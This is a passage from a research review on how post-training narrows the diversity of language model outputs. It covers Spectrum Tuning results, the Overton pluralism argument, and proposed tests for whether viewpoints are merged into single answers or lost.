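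The training data covers more than 90 tasks that have a range of right answers, including individual people's opinions, random draws and poems in a set form. Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers to it in random order. The model trains for one pass with the ordinary SFT loss, applied only to the answers.

The model predicts the first answer from the description alone. If the description is of an urn in which 70% of the balls are red, the loss is lowest when the model gives red a 70% probability. For later answers, the model can also use the earlier ones. If they come from one cautious person, the loss is lowest when the model expects more caution. The same training therefore favors a wide range of predictions for the first answer and predictions that adapt to the earlier answers after that.

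The team tested the method on three families of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using datasets that were not part of training. In the table, distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct distribution, and the other columns count distinct valid answers in 100 samples.

| Model | Distance | Distinct valid answers, description only | With three examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
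| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned version | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

The base models wrote few valid answers without examples, and the instruction-tuned models repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided both problems. The bottom row shows that further training can undo most of the narrowing in an instruction-tuned model. These gains carried over to new datasets, whereas Skobelev and colleagues, who used SFT on survey answers, had brought models close to human variety only on questions used in training.

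Spectrum Tuning had less effect on steerability. Accuracy on new multiple-choice tasks was about the same as the base models' in ten of fifteen cases, better in three and worse in two. It therefore mostly keeps the steerability that instruction tuning would have removed.

The resulting models are not good general assistants. On general tests, they score about as well as base models and worse than the instruction-tuned versions, and they often ignore requirements such as "in five words". When people judged which answers to open-ended prompts were valid, the tuned Gemma model gave more distinct valid answers than the other models tested on NoveltyBench prompts, but it did no better than the base model on a second set. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the best single answer and covering a distribution conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

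### Several views in one answer

Comparing separate answers to the same prompt may exaggerate how much information post-training removes. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-trained models combine the useful content of several base-model answers into one longer answer, so each answer is more varied even though the answers differ less from one another.

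One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about contested topics. Word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, which would normally count as a loss of diversity. But the chat model's answers were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the base model's. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model's answers mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently.

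Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. On 50 open-ended questions, they drew five base-model answers for each chat answer and had GPT-4 judge how much of each base-model answer the chat answer covered. Base-model answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that post-training had mainly removed poor material.

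This is a fair challenge to studies that only compare answers with one another, but the evidence comes mainly from small models and English questions, with GPT-4 as the judge of helpfulness. If the base model expressed a minority view clumsily, GPT-4 could rate the answer as unhelpful, and the view's disappearance would then look harmless. The comparison also misses views that the base model never expressed.

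Other evidence suggests that single answers leave out many viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means an answer covers every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. These scores do not establish that post-training removed the missing viewpoints.

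### How to tell the two readings apart

Many existing results, such as the drop in diversity in Think's answers to PRISM's prompts, could mean either that some views have disappeared or that every answer now lists the same views.

A better test would start with views that people hold and count how many appear in equal amounts of text from the base model and its post-trained version. If post-training gathers views into single answers, one long answer from the post-trained model should cover about as many valid views as several short ones from the base model. If post-training removes views, some that people hold will appear in the base model's answers but never in the post-trained model's, however many answers researchers sample.

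People who hold each view would also need to judge whether the answer represents it fairly, because a view can be counted as covered even if it gets only half a sentence. Researchers could then ask the post-trained model for each missing view by name. A good answer would suggest that the model's default answers are narrow, while a poor one would suggest that the model has become less steerable.

Stories offer a simpler check, since one story can't combine the plots of ten others. Combining several answers into one therefore doesn't plausibly explain why Think's and Instruct's stories lost variety.
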